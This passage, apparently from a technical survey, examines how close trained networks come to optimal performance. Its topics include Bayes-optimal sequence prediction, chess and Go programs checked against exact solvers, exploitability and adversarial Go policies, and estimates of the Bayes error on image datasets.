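The proofs described so far cover very small networks or very narrow comparisons. Measuring how far a network is from the optimum is much easier than proving it near-optimal, provided the optimum is known. An experimenter can ensure this by writing the program that generates the data. The program draws hidden parameters at random, such as the bias of a coin, and generates a sequence of observations from them. The network trains on many of these sequences without seeing the parameters. Because the experimenter wrote the program, Bayes' rule gives the best possible forecast after any history. The experimenter then runs the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor on the same new sequences and measures the gap between their average losses.

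This kind of training produces a metalearner, because when every sequence comes from a new coin, the only useful thing a network can learn is how to learn about the next coin.

### Agents trained on many small tasks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tried this on 14 tasks with recurrent networks, which read one observation at a time and carry a running state forward. Ten tasks involved predicting the next observation, such as a coin toss or a draw from a Gaussian. The other four were two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. An agent that always plays the machine that has paid better so far may never discover that the other one is better, so the best policy must also account for what each play would reveal. The Gittins index, a classical method, gives that policy exactly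 for simple bandits.

Over sequences of 20 steps, the trained networks' forecasts and earnings were almost indistinguishable from those of Bayes-optimal agents. Networks with different random starting weights behaved differently early in training but nearly the same by the end.

Mikulik and colleagues also looked for the Bayesian calculation inside the networks. They trained small translator networks to convert the recurrent network's state into the Bayesian agent's state and back, then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but the reverse sometimes failed. They suspect that the network's state also records things that don't matter. A Bayes-optimal predictor of coin flips only has to remember the numbers of heads and tails, but heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads may leave the network in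 different states, which a translator can't recover from the counts alone. Training doesn't penalise this extra detail. Similarity between the states alone is weak evidence that a network has learned the Bayesian calculation, because untrained networks often scored about as well on it. A random recurrent network retains enough of its history for a translator to recover the counts.

According to Feder and Urbanke, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) later found that transformers and recurrent networks could reach the loss of context-tree weighting, a data-compression method for sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones.

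In the bandit tasks, "optimal" means earning the highest average reward. An optimal agent is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, and it treats an unfamiliar situation as if it knew the odds. People often avoid risk and ambiguity, which may be sensible where safety matters. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to both. Those agents are suboptimal by the usual standard, even if their designers prefer them.

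The prediction tasks that Mikulik and colleagues chose are probably easier than average for a network. They picked distributions whose Bayesian predictors need only a few running totals, so that the optimum could be computed. They caution that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it.

### Sources with hidden structure

Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources where the best prediction is harder to work out. They started with the coins from the earlier example, training one network on the two-sort bag and another on biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, and tested both on coins from the two-sort bag. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on that bag was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The exact Bayesian predictors for the two training distributions differ by 2.290 bits on the same tosses,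 so the network gained almost exactly as much from training on the bag as a Bayesian predictor gains from knowing it.

In their other sources, the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one, which are listed in a table with a row for each symbol. One source has 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values from 1 to 8, and the two values evolve independently. A predictor that ignores this independence has to learn a 64-by-64 table with 4,032 free numbers, while one that uses it needs only two 8-by-8 tables with 112 in total. If each symbol always stands for the same pair, a two-layer transformer can exploit this structure. It was as much as 0.124 bits from the optimum after 32 symbols, but within 0.009 bits after 1,024.

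A harder version of the task hides the pairs. It can be illustrated with a deck of 16 cards, one for each combination of two colours and eight ranks. The next card's colour depends only on the current card's colour, and its rank only on the current card's rank. The predictor receives only labels from 1 to 16, randomly reassigned to the cards for each new sequence, so it has to infer from the sequence which labels share a colour and which share a rank.

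To calculate the optimum, Feder and Urbanke decoded the sequence into colours and ranks under every possible labelling and used a formula to compute the sequence's probability under each one. The Bayes-optimal forecast is the average of the forecasts under all the labellings, weighted by these probabilities. There are 259,459,200 labellings that differ in more than the names of the colours or ranks, so identifying one takes about 28 bits of information. Over 1,024 predictions, the Bayes-optimal predictor loses 27.5 bits more than a predictor that receives the labelling in advance, though by the end its predictions are nearly as good.

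The table gives the regret after 1,024 symbols, measured against a predictor that knows all the hidden parameters.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret in bits (two runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian, receives the labelling | – | 0.037 |
| Bayes-optimal | – | 0.038 |
| Bayesian, ignores colours and ranks | – | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformer | 6.4 million | 0.143, 0.134 |
| Two-layer transformer | 25.6 million | 0.128, 0.120 |
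| Four-layer transformer | 6.4 million | 0.109, 0.075 |
| Four-layer transformer | 25.6 million | 0.107, 0.056 |
| Eight-layer transformer | 25.6 million | 0.040, 0.040 |

After the shorter training, the two-layer networks are within 0.01 to 0.02 bits of the Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 labels as one ordinary chain. If Feder and Urbanke had computed only that reference, the networks would have looked nearly optimal, even though the networks' regret is about three and a half times that of the true optimum. A network can be close to the optimum of a simpler problem than the one its designers posed, and researchers who consider only the simpler problem won't notice. This is a serious worry for real data, where nobody knows all the structure that a better predictor could exploit.

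The table also helps to identify the causes of the gaps. Quadrupling the training data did little to reduce the gap for the two-layer networks, as one would expect if two layers are too few to represent the optimal predictor well. Two four-layer runs had the same architecture and the same amount of training, but one finished with nearly twice the regret of the other, a difference of 0.05 bits per symbol averaged over whole sequences. The worse run is therefore at least 0.05 bits per symbol above the best its architecture can do on these sequences, so much of its gap comes from training rather than a shortage of layers. The eight-layer networks nearly reached the optimum, but they were also wider and had a different learning-rate schedule, so depth alone may not explain their better performance.

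Another 64-symbol source has a few symbols that are common throughout the sequence, like frequent words in a text, so what follows one symbol helps predict what follows the others. After 64 symbols, the two-layer networks were up to 0.22 bits from the optimum, and the eight-layer networks were within 0.007. The optimum has no simple formula after the first few symbols, so Feder and Urbanke estimated it by random sampling. They repeated each calculation with a different random seed and put the numerical error after 64 symbols below 0.002 bits, which is small enough for a gap of 0.007 to be meaningful.

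They also trained networks on a mixture of three sources without revealing which one had produced each sequence. The best predictor then weights the three forecasts by how well each source fits the symbols so far. After four symbols, the four-layer networks were about 0.005 and 0.003 bits from this optimum. Two of the sources overlap so much that even an endless sequence may not be enough to tell which one produced it, in which case a Bayes-optimal predictor keeps giving weight to both.

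### Matching the optimum's mistakes

A low loss on familiar data is weak evidence of how a network makes its forecasts, because many different rules could have losses within a few thousandths of a bit of each other. A better test is to run the network on a kind of data it never trained on, where the predictor that was optimal in training does badly. If the network makes the same unusual mistakes as that predictor, it has probably learned the same method.

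Feder and Urbanke took the networks trained on visible pairs and shuffled the 64 labels once at the start of each test sequence. The Bayesian predictor for the training source goes on reading each label as its old pair. Write U and V for the two values it reads off the current symbol, and U′ and V′ for the next ones. These no longer evolve independently, but the predictor can only ever fit two separate chains. As the sequence grows, its regret approaches

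H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is the average remaining uncertainty in bits. The first two terms give the lowest loss that two separate chains can reach, and the last is the lowest loss that the source allows. In one setting these come to 5.345 and 3.108 bits, so the predicted regret is 2.237 bits, a number that Feder and Urbanke calculated from the test sources alone. It is the limit for an endless sequence. After 1,024 symbols the Bayesian predictor's actual regret was 2.299 bits and the two-layer transformer's was 2.309. Two four-layer transformers came even closer, at 2.300 and 2.305.

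Guessing uniformly among 64 symbols has a loss of six bits per symbol, so two separate chains predict only slightly better than guessing, even though the shuffled source is exactly as predictable as the original. A network that is within 0.01 bits of the optimum on its training source can lose more than two bits per symbol when only the labels change, and the calculation implies that a longer sequence would not help.

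After 32 symbols, the two-layer network was 0.21 bits worse than the Bayesian predictor, and the four-layer networks were about 0.06 bits worse. Any learner that fits two separate chains well eventually has the same regret, whether or not it uses Bayesian inference. The result is good evidence that the network had learned the assumption of two independent values, but weaker evidence about how it estimates each chain.

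The same caution applies when the source changes midway. Feder and Urbanke replaced one or both of the 8-by-8 tables after 256 symbols, without telling the predictors. By the end of the sequence, replacing one table had raised the network's regret by 0.173 bits, and replacing both had raised it by 0.350 bits. That is close to the doubling expected from Bayesian theory, but as they note, any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show it. The network's regret also followed the Bayesian predictor's through the jump and the slow recovery, which is a more specific finding.

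Two other tests used the training sources to isolate particular abilities. When a symbol appears for the first time, a predictor has no record of what follows it. In one setting of the source with common symbols, the Bayes-optimal predictor can still do 0.799 bits better than uniform guessing by using what has followed other symbols. The transformer did 0.793 bits better. In a control source, where other symbols don't help, the transformer's forecasts were within 0.001 bits of uniform, while a rule based on symbol counts did 0.07 to 0.41 bits worse.

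Feder and Urbanke measured how much the order of symbols helps prediction by training a twin network on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn how common each symbol is but not which symbols tend to follow which. In a setting where order matters, the ordinary network beat its twin by 0.263 bits after 64 symbols, compared with 0.262 bits in the equivalent Bayesian comparison. Where order is irrelevant, looking for it made both the network's and the Bayesian predictor's predictions worse, but after 32 symbols the network's had worsened by about twice as much.

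The failure is clearer with coins. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 for 128 tosses and 0.8 from then on. The Bayesian predictor for the two-sort bag assumes that the coin never changes. By the switch there have been about 26 heads and 102 tails, and the predictor keeps favouring 0.2 until heads catch up with tails, which takes about another 128 tosses. For most of that time its loss is 1.2 bits per toss higher than necessary. The network trained on the same bag was also slow to adapt, but it started to recover earlier, and on the 228th toss its average regret was 0.17 bits lower than the Bayesian predictor's.

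The likely reason is that training never covered such a history. By that point about 106 of the 228 tosses have come up heads, whereas the coins in the bag produce about 46 or 182 heads, so 106 would practically never occur. No training example had corrected the network's forecast there, and that forecast happened to be better than the Bayesian one. Evenly spread biases produce every proportion of heads, and the network trained on them stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference throughout. A network that matches the optimal predictor on the training distribution therefore won't necessarily make the same mistakes as that predictor everywhere else.

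### When the training optimum is the wrong answer

Feder and Urbanke drew new parameters for every sequence. Training sets often contain a limited number of tasks, and then the predictor that minimises the training loss may do poorly on a new task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied whether a transformer trained on such a set learns that predictor or one that does better on new tasks.

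Raventós and colleagues trained a transformer on M tasks, each defined by a hidden list w of eight numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The transformer reads up to 16 examples of a task, each with an input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each target from its input and the earlier examples. The M tasks stayed fixed throughout training, but the inputs and noise were new each time. Which of two estimators is optimal depends on where the test tasks come from.

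For the M training tasks, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of the M lists, with each weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of that list on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For new tasks from the whole Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares pulled slightly towards zero:

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

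where the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their targets and I is the identity matrix.

To see how the weighted average and ridge regression differ, suppose each task is a line defined only by its slope. The training tasks have slopes of 1 and 3, and the examples come from a line with a slope of 2.2. As examples accumulate, the weighted average's estimate of the slope approaches 3, because 3 is closer to 2.2 than 1 is, while ridge regression's estimate approaches 2.2.

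With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the weighted average, performing optimally on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks, M, grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression much faster than the weighted average itself did. Raventós and colleagues also added more training data without adding tasks. When M was in the thousands, up to a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (about 16,000 to 33,000), the extra data moved the network towards the weighted average, which is the optimum for its training tasks. Surprisingly, above the threshold, more data moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the weighted average has a lower training loss.

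One less interesting explanation is that the network couldn't tell so many tasks apart, in which case it might resemble a blurred weighted average, with each of the M lists spread into a small cloud. But on new tasks it beat even the blurred estimator with the best possible amount of blur. Insufficient training is harder to exclude. When they trained a smaller network four times as long, its threshold didn't move, but no finite run can show what would happen eventually. The threshold was lower for this smaller network, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and it also fell when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

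This case is a problem for the forward inference. Someone who assumed that training had produced the optimal predictor for the training objective would expect the network to fail on new tasks, and above the threshold they would be wrong. The network works on new tasks because it is suboptimal on its training data.

### Recovering what a network implicitly assumes

Different assumptions about the source can lead to the same forecast. Before the first toss, the best forecast is 0.5 for a bag of fair coins, for the two-sort bag, and for a bag with every bias equally likely. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a sampling method to tell such cases apart.

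The method generates a long sequence of tosses from the network. It starts with no tosses, draws the next one at random using the network's forecast, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The share of heads in the sequence estimates the bias of one imaginary coin. Generating many such sequences gives a distribution of biases, which is the network's implied prior. The shares would cluster around 0.2 and 0.8 for a good predictor trained on the two-sort bag, and around 0.5 for one trained on fair coins. Starting from observed tosses instead gives the implied posterior, which is the distribution of biases the forecasts imply after those tosses. Aswadi and colleagues tried this on a network trained with every bias equally likely, using a prompt of 32 tosses with five heads for the posterior. Both distributions closely matched the exact Bayesian ones.

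They then repeated the task-diversity experiments with linear regression, draws of coloured balls from urns, and chains in which each symbol depends on the previous one. With four or eight training tasks, the implied prior matched the set of training tasks. As they added tasks, the implied posterior moved away from the one based on the training tasks and towards the one based on the whole population of tasks. In the urn experiment, the shift appeared in the posteriors but not in the networks' next-draw forecasts at the prompt length used.

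With an intermediate number of training tasks, they also reproduced an effect that Carroll and colleagues reported in 2025. Early in training, the network behaves as if new tasks could come from the whole population. With further training, it specialises in the tasks it has seen, which brings it closer to its training optimum but makes it worse at new tasks.

When Aswadi and colleagues gave the regression network, trained on eight tasks, examples from a new task, its implied posterior matched neither reference, and the reason is unknown. The network may in fact differ from both, or the sampling method may have failed. The method assumes that the order of observations eventually stops mattering in the sequences the network generates. An exact Bayesian predictor for these regression tasks always meets this condition, but a trained network only approximates one, and the condition is hard to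 check.

### Language models and Bayesian consistency

Nobody can repeat these measurements for natural language, because nobody knows the program that produces it. Feder and Urbanke's largest network has 26 million parameters, and their largest alphabet has 64 symbols. They suggest that their results have counterparts in language models, for instance that a mismatch between a model's training data and an unusual text will continue to hurt its predictions however long the prompt is. They haven't tested this prediction.

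Researchers can still test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another. If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian forecast must equal the average of the possible forecasts after one more observation, weighted by the probability the predictor gives each outcome. With the two-sort bag, the forecast after one head is 0.68. A second head would raise it to about 0.765, and a tail would return it to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is again 0.68. If a predictor gave 0.68 now but would give 0.80 after a second head and 0.5 after a tail, the average would be 0.704, and no prior over coins could produce those forecasts.

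Feder and Urbanke report that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) derived a condition of this kind and found that language models violate it. This is evidence against language models carrying out exact Bayesian inference on the examples in a prompt. The violation may not be a mistake in reasoning, though, because the order of items in ordinary text often carries information, and a model that had learned this could reasonably treat a list of coin tosses as something other than repeated tosses of one coin. Satisfying the condition would also show little about optimality, since a model that always answered 0.5 would satisfy it.

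## Games and search problems with known solutions

When researchers write the program that generates a network's data, they can compute the best possible forecast. In chess and Go, the rules determine the best result from every position, but that result is hard to compute. Computers have solved some endgames and puzzles by exhaustive search, so researchers can check whether each of a network's moves in them is correct.

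Play can be measured against a position's minimax value, the result if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of human chess players, counts a move as an error if it worsens that value for the player who makes it. Endgame tablebases list the value of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A program can build such a table by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks each checkmated position as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and as lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

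Go is much harder to solve. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), exhaustive search has solved the 5×5 board and most rectangular boards with up to 30 points, whereas a full board has 361.

Without a solution, people can badly misjudge how close a program is to perfect. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) gives the example of awari, an African board game whose top two programs were thought to play almost perfectly. When Romein and Bal solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

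### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess mostly by playing against itself. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In normal play, a search uses the probabilities to choose which continuations to explore and averages the resulting estimates. Each step, called a simulation, typically adds one position to the search. Without search, the program plays the move with the highest probability.

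Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on 20.7 million positions from three endgames with three pieces and six with four. They used only positions where a wrong move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake only if it did, so a slow win counted as correct. An early network, 60 updates from random weights, made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions. A strong network made mistakes in 0.23% of them, and using 400 simulations per move reduced this to 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions.

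In the thesis *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) also sampled 1% of the positions in a difficult five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). The table gives the strong network's error rates.

| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces (one endgame) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0 | 0.001% | 0.052% |
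| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The error rate rises steeply with the number of pieces, although some of the last jump may come from the choice of a hard endgame. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and no tablebase covers anything close to that.

Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by their distance from checkmate and found that the bare network did worst at distances with few positions, even when checkmate was close. A natural explanation is that such positions were rare in training, but the researchers left counting how often they appeared to future work. Drawn positions make up 3.4% of the queen-against-rook endgame, and the bare network made mistakes in about 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of won positions. With 400 simulations, the remaining mistakes in that endgame were all at long distances from checkmate.

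More search usually helps, but it can replace a right move with a wrong one. In one five-piece position that Haque examined, the network without search chose a winning rook move. After 36 simulations, the search switched to a king move that only draws, and it didn't settle on a winning move again until about 80,000 simulations. The search averages the network's estimates of later positions, so if those estimates are consistently wrong, a longer search can make the choice worse before improving it.

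In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) ran similar tests on newer versions of Leela and its rival Stockfish. With king, queen and rook against king and pawn, Stockfish without search threw away the win in only 0.26% of winning positions. But in 87% of those mistakes the black pawn was under attack, and human players rarely miss the chance to capture it. Strong programs can also miss long forced sequences. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate, and spent 92.5% of the search on a single first move. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives another position in which Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves, which a conventional chess search would typically find almost instantly.

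All of these error rates weight every tested position equally, but some positions occur in games far more often than others, so Leela's error rate in actual play could be higher or lower. The networks are also several years old, so the results are for those versions and not the best program available now.

### Go endgames with an exact solver

Late in a game of Go, the board often splits into small regions that no longer affect each other. A solver can analyse each region separately and combine the results, which makes some full-sized endgames solvable. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play and combines a network with search.

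On 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with a search of 100 visits (a visit is roughly one simulation). On 126 mostly easier positions, the figures were 94% and 98%. As the search increased to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one problem, KataGo never found the only winning move, and it estimated every move's chance of winning at below 40%.

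Small error rates also add up over a game. A player who is right 98% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting five critical decisions in a row right. When KataGo played winning positions from the easier set against the solver, using 500 visits per move, it won 90.8% of them.

### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. A tour can be nearly as short as the best one, so the usual measure is the percentage by which it exceeds the shortest length. If four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the shortest tour follows the sides and has length 4. A tour that uses both diagonals has length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83, which is 21% longer.

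We can prove that 4 is optimal without checking the other tours. Every tour uses two roads at each city, so its length is at least half the total of the two shortest roads at every city. For the square, this lower bound is ½ × 4 × 2 = 4. Exact solvers such as Concorde can use much stronger lower bounds to prove tours optimal for maps with thousands of cities. The lower bound certifies a good answer, as the duality gap does for two-layer networks. But it certifies only one tour, and the network that produced that tour may do badly on another map.

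Results for one map size may not hold for another. Suppose a solver has a 1% chance of making a small detour at each city, independently of the others. Its percentage gap stays about the same as the map grows, but its chance of finding the exact optimum falls from 37% with 100 cities to 0.004% with 1,000. A trained network may do worse, because a larger map can contain arrangements unlike anything in its training data. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (2026) addresses this problem for solvers that produce a tour by gradually refining random noise, and *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) cites several methods for handling larger maps. The survey also cites NeuroLKH, which combines a network with a strong classical heuristic. When such a hybrid finds nearly optimal tours, the network is only partly responsible, just as search accounts for much of Leela's accuracy.

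### Exploitability

So far the question has been how often a network errs on a fixed set of problems. In a game, the opponent chooses which problems the network faces. Exploitability measures how much a player loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beating it:

exploitability of σ = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ),

where σ is the player's strategy, τ is the opponent's, u(σ, τ) is the player's average score, and v is the average score that perfect play guarantees.

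In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores one point, a loss minus one and a tie zero. Perfect play is to choose each option a third of the time, which guarantees an average of zero. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each still breaks even against a uniform opponent. Against an opponent who always plays paper, this player wins with scissors 30% of the time and loses with rock 40% of the time, for an average of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. This is the most any opponent can win on average, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

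Playing against the uniform opponent can't reveal the weakness, because every strategy averages zero against it, even always playing rock, which has an exploitability of 1. Playing against a copy of oneself can't reveal it either, since every strategy averages zero against itself. An opponent who always plays paper does expose the rock-heavy player, even though that opponent would lose every game to someone who always plays scissors.

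### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to compute a program's exploitability exactly. But any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on exploitability, just as a better network proves that a given network is not optimal.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give two reasons to expect Go programs trained by self-play to be hard to exploit. They note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play. They also cite an argument that in games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as skill increases. They tested this expectation by training an adversary solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

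The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting estimated to be much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo misjudges. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects that it is losing just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

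If the players alternate colours and draws are impossible, a perfect player wins at least half its games against anyone, because one of the colours has a forced win. If KataGo lost 97% of its games under those conditions, its win rate against this opponent would be at least 47 percentage points below a perfect player's.

A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have since used the same strategy to beat several other strong programs.

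### Attempts to remove the weakness

KataGo's developers started some of its self-play games from positions containing the ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. New attackers beat all three:

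| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but what a network learned from one often did not transfer to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays an opponent with the same blind spot may never learn to correct it. The transformer's failure is evidence against blaming convolutional networks, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

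The defences had some effect. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Training against any one fixed attack also took little compute compared with finding the attack, so training against enough attacks might eventually produce a robust program. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different strategies, or aiming directly at unexploitable play, as programs for poker and Stratego have done.

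KataGo is still a strong player, but this shows that superhuman results against ordinary opponents put no useful limit on how badly a program can do against the worst one. A user may reasonably reply that average play matters more. People use KataGo to practise and to review their games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses between its release in 2019 and their own work. Guarding against every opponent can even lower a player's score against some of them. Against people who choose scissors 40% of the time and rock and paper 30% each, the rock-heavy player gains 0.01 points per game, while the unexploitable uniform player gains nothing.

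This reply is right as long as the opponents stay the same. An engineering requirement that covers the worst case needs a different kind of evidence, and even an average can go out of date. After Wang and colleagues published the ring strategy, people could learn to use it, which made KataGo's earlier record a less reliable guide to how it would do against them.

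## Real datasets, where the best possible score must be estimated

For photographs and ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the best possible score from a collection of examples, usually with one label each, because there is no tablebase or known generating program from which to compute it. The error in this estimate can easily be larger than the gap between the network's score and the best possible one.

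### Why the Bayes error is hard to estimate

Any classifier's error rate on fresh data gives an upper limit on the Bayes error, apart from sampling noise. Finding a lower limit above zero is much harder. A network with an error rate of 3% is close to optimal if the Bayes error is 2.9%, but far from it if the Bayes error is 0.1%.

To compute the Bayes error directly, we would need the probability of each label given each input. With coins, we can collect all the sequences that start with a head and count what comes next. But a photograph typically appears in a dataset only once, so we can't estimate its label probabilities by counting. Pooling similar photographs would give us more to count, but it works badly when each input consists of many numbers. Suppose every number lies between 0 and 1, and we want every possible input to have an example that differs from it by at most about 0.1 in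 each number. That takes roughly 10 examples if inputs have one number, 100 if they have two, and 10 billion if they have ten. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Theisen and colleagues point out that most estimators of this type need a sample that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule gives a lower bound on the Bayes error. The rule gives each new input the label of its nearest neighbour in the data. Suppose there are two labels, and the less likely one has a probability of 32% for every input. If the neighbour is practically identical to the new input, their labels differ with probability 2 × 0.32 × 0.68, or about 44%. An error rate of about 44% for the rule therefore implies a Bayes error of about 32%. If the uncertainty varies between inputs, the same calculation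 gives a lower bound. In a real image dataset, however, the nearest neighbour may be a very different picture, so the rule makes extra mistakes and the calculated bound can end up above the true Bayes error.

### An exact answer for an approximate dataset

Theisen and colleagues built an artificial distribution that resembles the dataset and computed that distribution's Bayes error, which is easier than finding the Bayes error of the real data.

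They used a normalising flow, a network that turns a random point into an image and can be run backwards to recover the point from the image. The points for each class come from a Gaussian distribution with its own centre but the same shape as the others. Training adjusts the distributions and the network together to make the real images as probable as possible.

Anyone who sees a generated image can recover the point behind it, and vice versa, so both carry the same information about the class. The Bayes error for the images is therefore the same as for the clouds, where it is much easier to compute. With two equally common classes, it is

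1 − Φ(δ/2),

where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the Bayes error is about 16%. There is no such formula for more than two classes, but since the clouds have the same shape, the boundaries between them are flat, and a numerical method can compute the answer efficiently. Memory limits kept the experiments to images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

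The method also produces realistic tasks with a known optimum. Doubling the spread of the clouds in the two-class example raises the Bayes error from 16% to 31%, and halving the original spread lowers it to about 2%. Theisen and colleagues generated versions of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, at several levels of difficulty and trained a strong image network on 60,000 examples of each. The network came close to the optimum on the easy versions and fell further short on the harder ones, although some of that gap may be estimation error.

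For the real datasets, they compared the flow's Bayes error with the best published error they could find in 2021:

| Dataset | Estimated Bayes error | Best published error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| EMNIST digits | 0.12% | 0.57% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.80% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 2.46% | 0.3% |
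| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| EMNIST letters | 4.37% | 4.12% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST balanced | 9.47% | 8.95% |
| EMNIST by merge | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| EMNIST by class | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On six of the eleven datasets, the best network had a lower error than the estimated optimum, which would be impossible on average if the estimates were right. On CIFAR-10, the estimate implies that even the best possible classifier would get about 246 of the 10,000 test images wrong, but the best network got only about 30 wrong, a difference too large to be luck. The flow fitted the CIFAR-10 photographs poorly, and Theisen and colleagues suspect that it had too few training images.

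The other five cases are weaker evidence. On Fashion-MNIST the difference is about 27 images in 10,000, and chance alone would often produce a difference of about 18. The record holder is also the best of many networks that researchers tested on the same images, so luck probably raised its score a little.

A trained network can therefore disprove an estimated optimum by beating it, but agreement with the estimate is much weaker evidence. If progress on CIFAR-10 had stopped at an error of 2.5%, the estimate of 2.46% would have made that network look almost optimal, although we now know that at least seven in eight of its mistakes were avoidable.

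The estimates may also be too low. On MNIST, the flow's Bayes error is one mistake in 10,000 images, and the best network made 16. Networks may still be able to improve, or the test set may contain a few illegible or mislabelled digits that the flow didn't model. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge there is no obvious way to check how close the flow's Bayes error is to the true one. They attribute the large gaps in the last two rows to a lack of research on those datasets. Their estimates are better for ranking datasets by difficulty. Among the six datasets that the flow fitted best, the order of the estimates matches the order of the published errors.

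### Asking people how uncertain they are

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, found a way to estimate the Bayes error without looking at the inputs at all. With two classes, the Bayes error is the average probability of the less likely label:

average of min(c, 1 − c),

where c is the probability that an input belongs to the first class, known as its soft label. Four images with soft labels of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 contribute 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives an estimate of 17.5%. The number of pixels doesn't matter, because the calculation never uses them.

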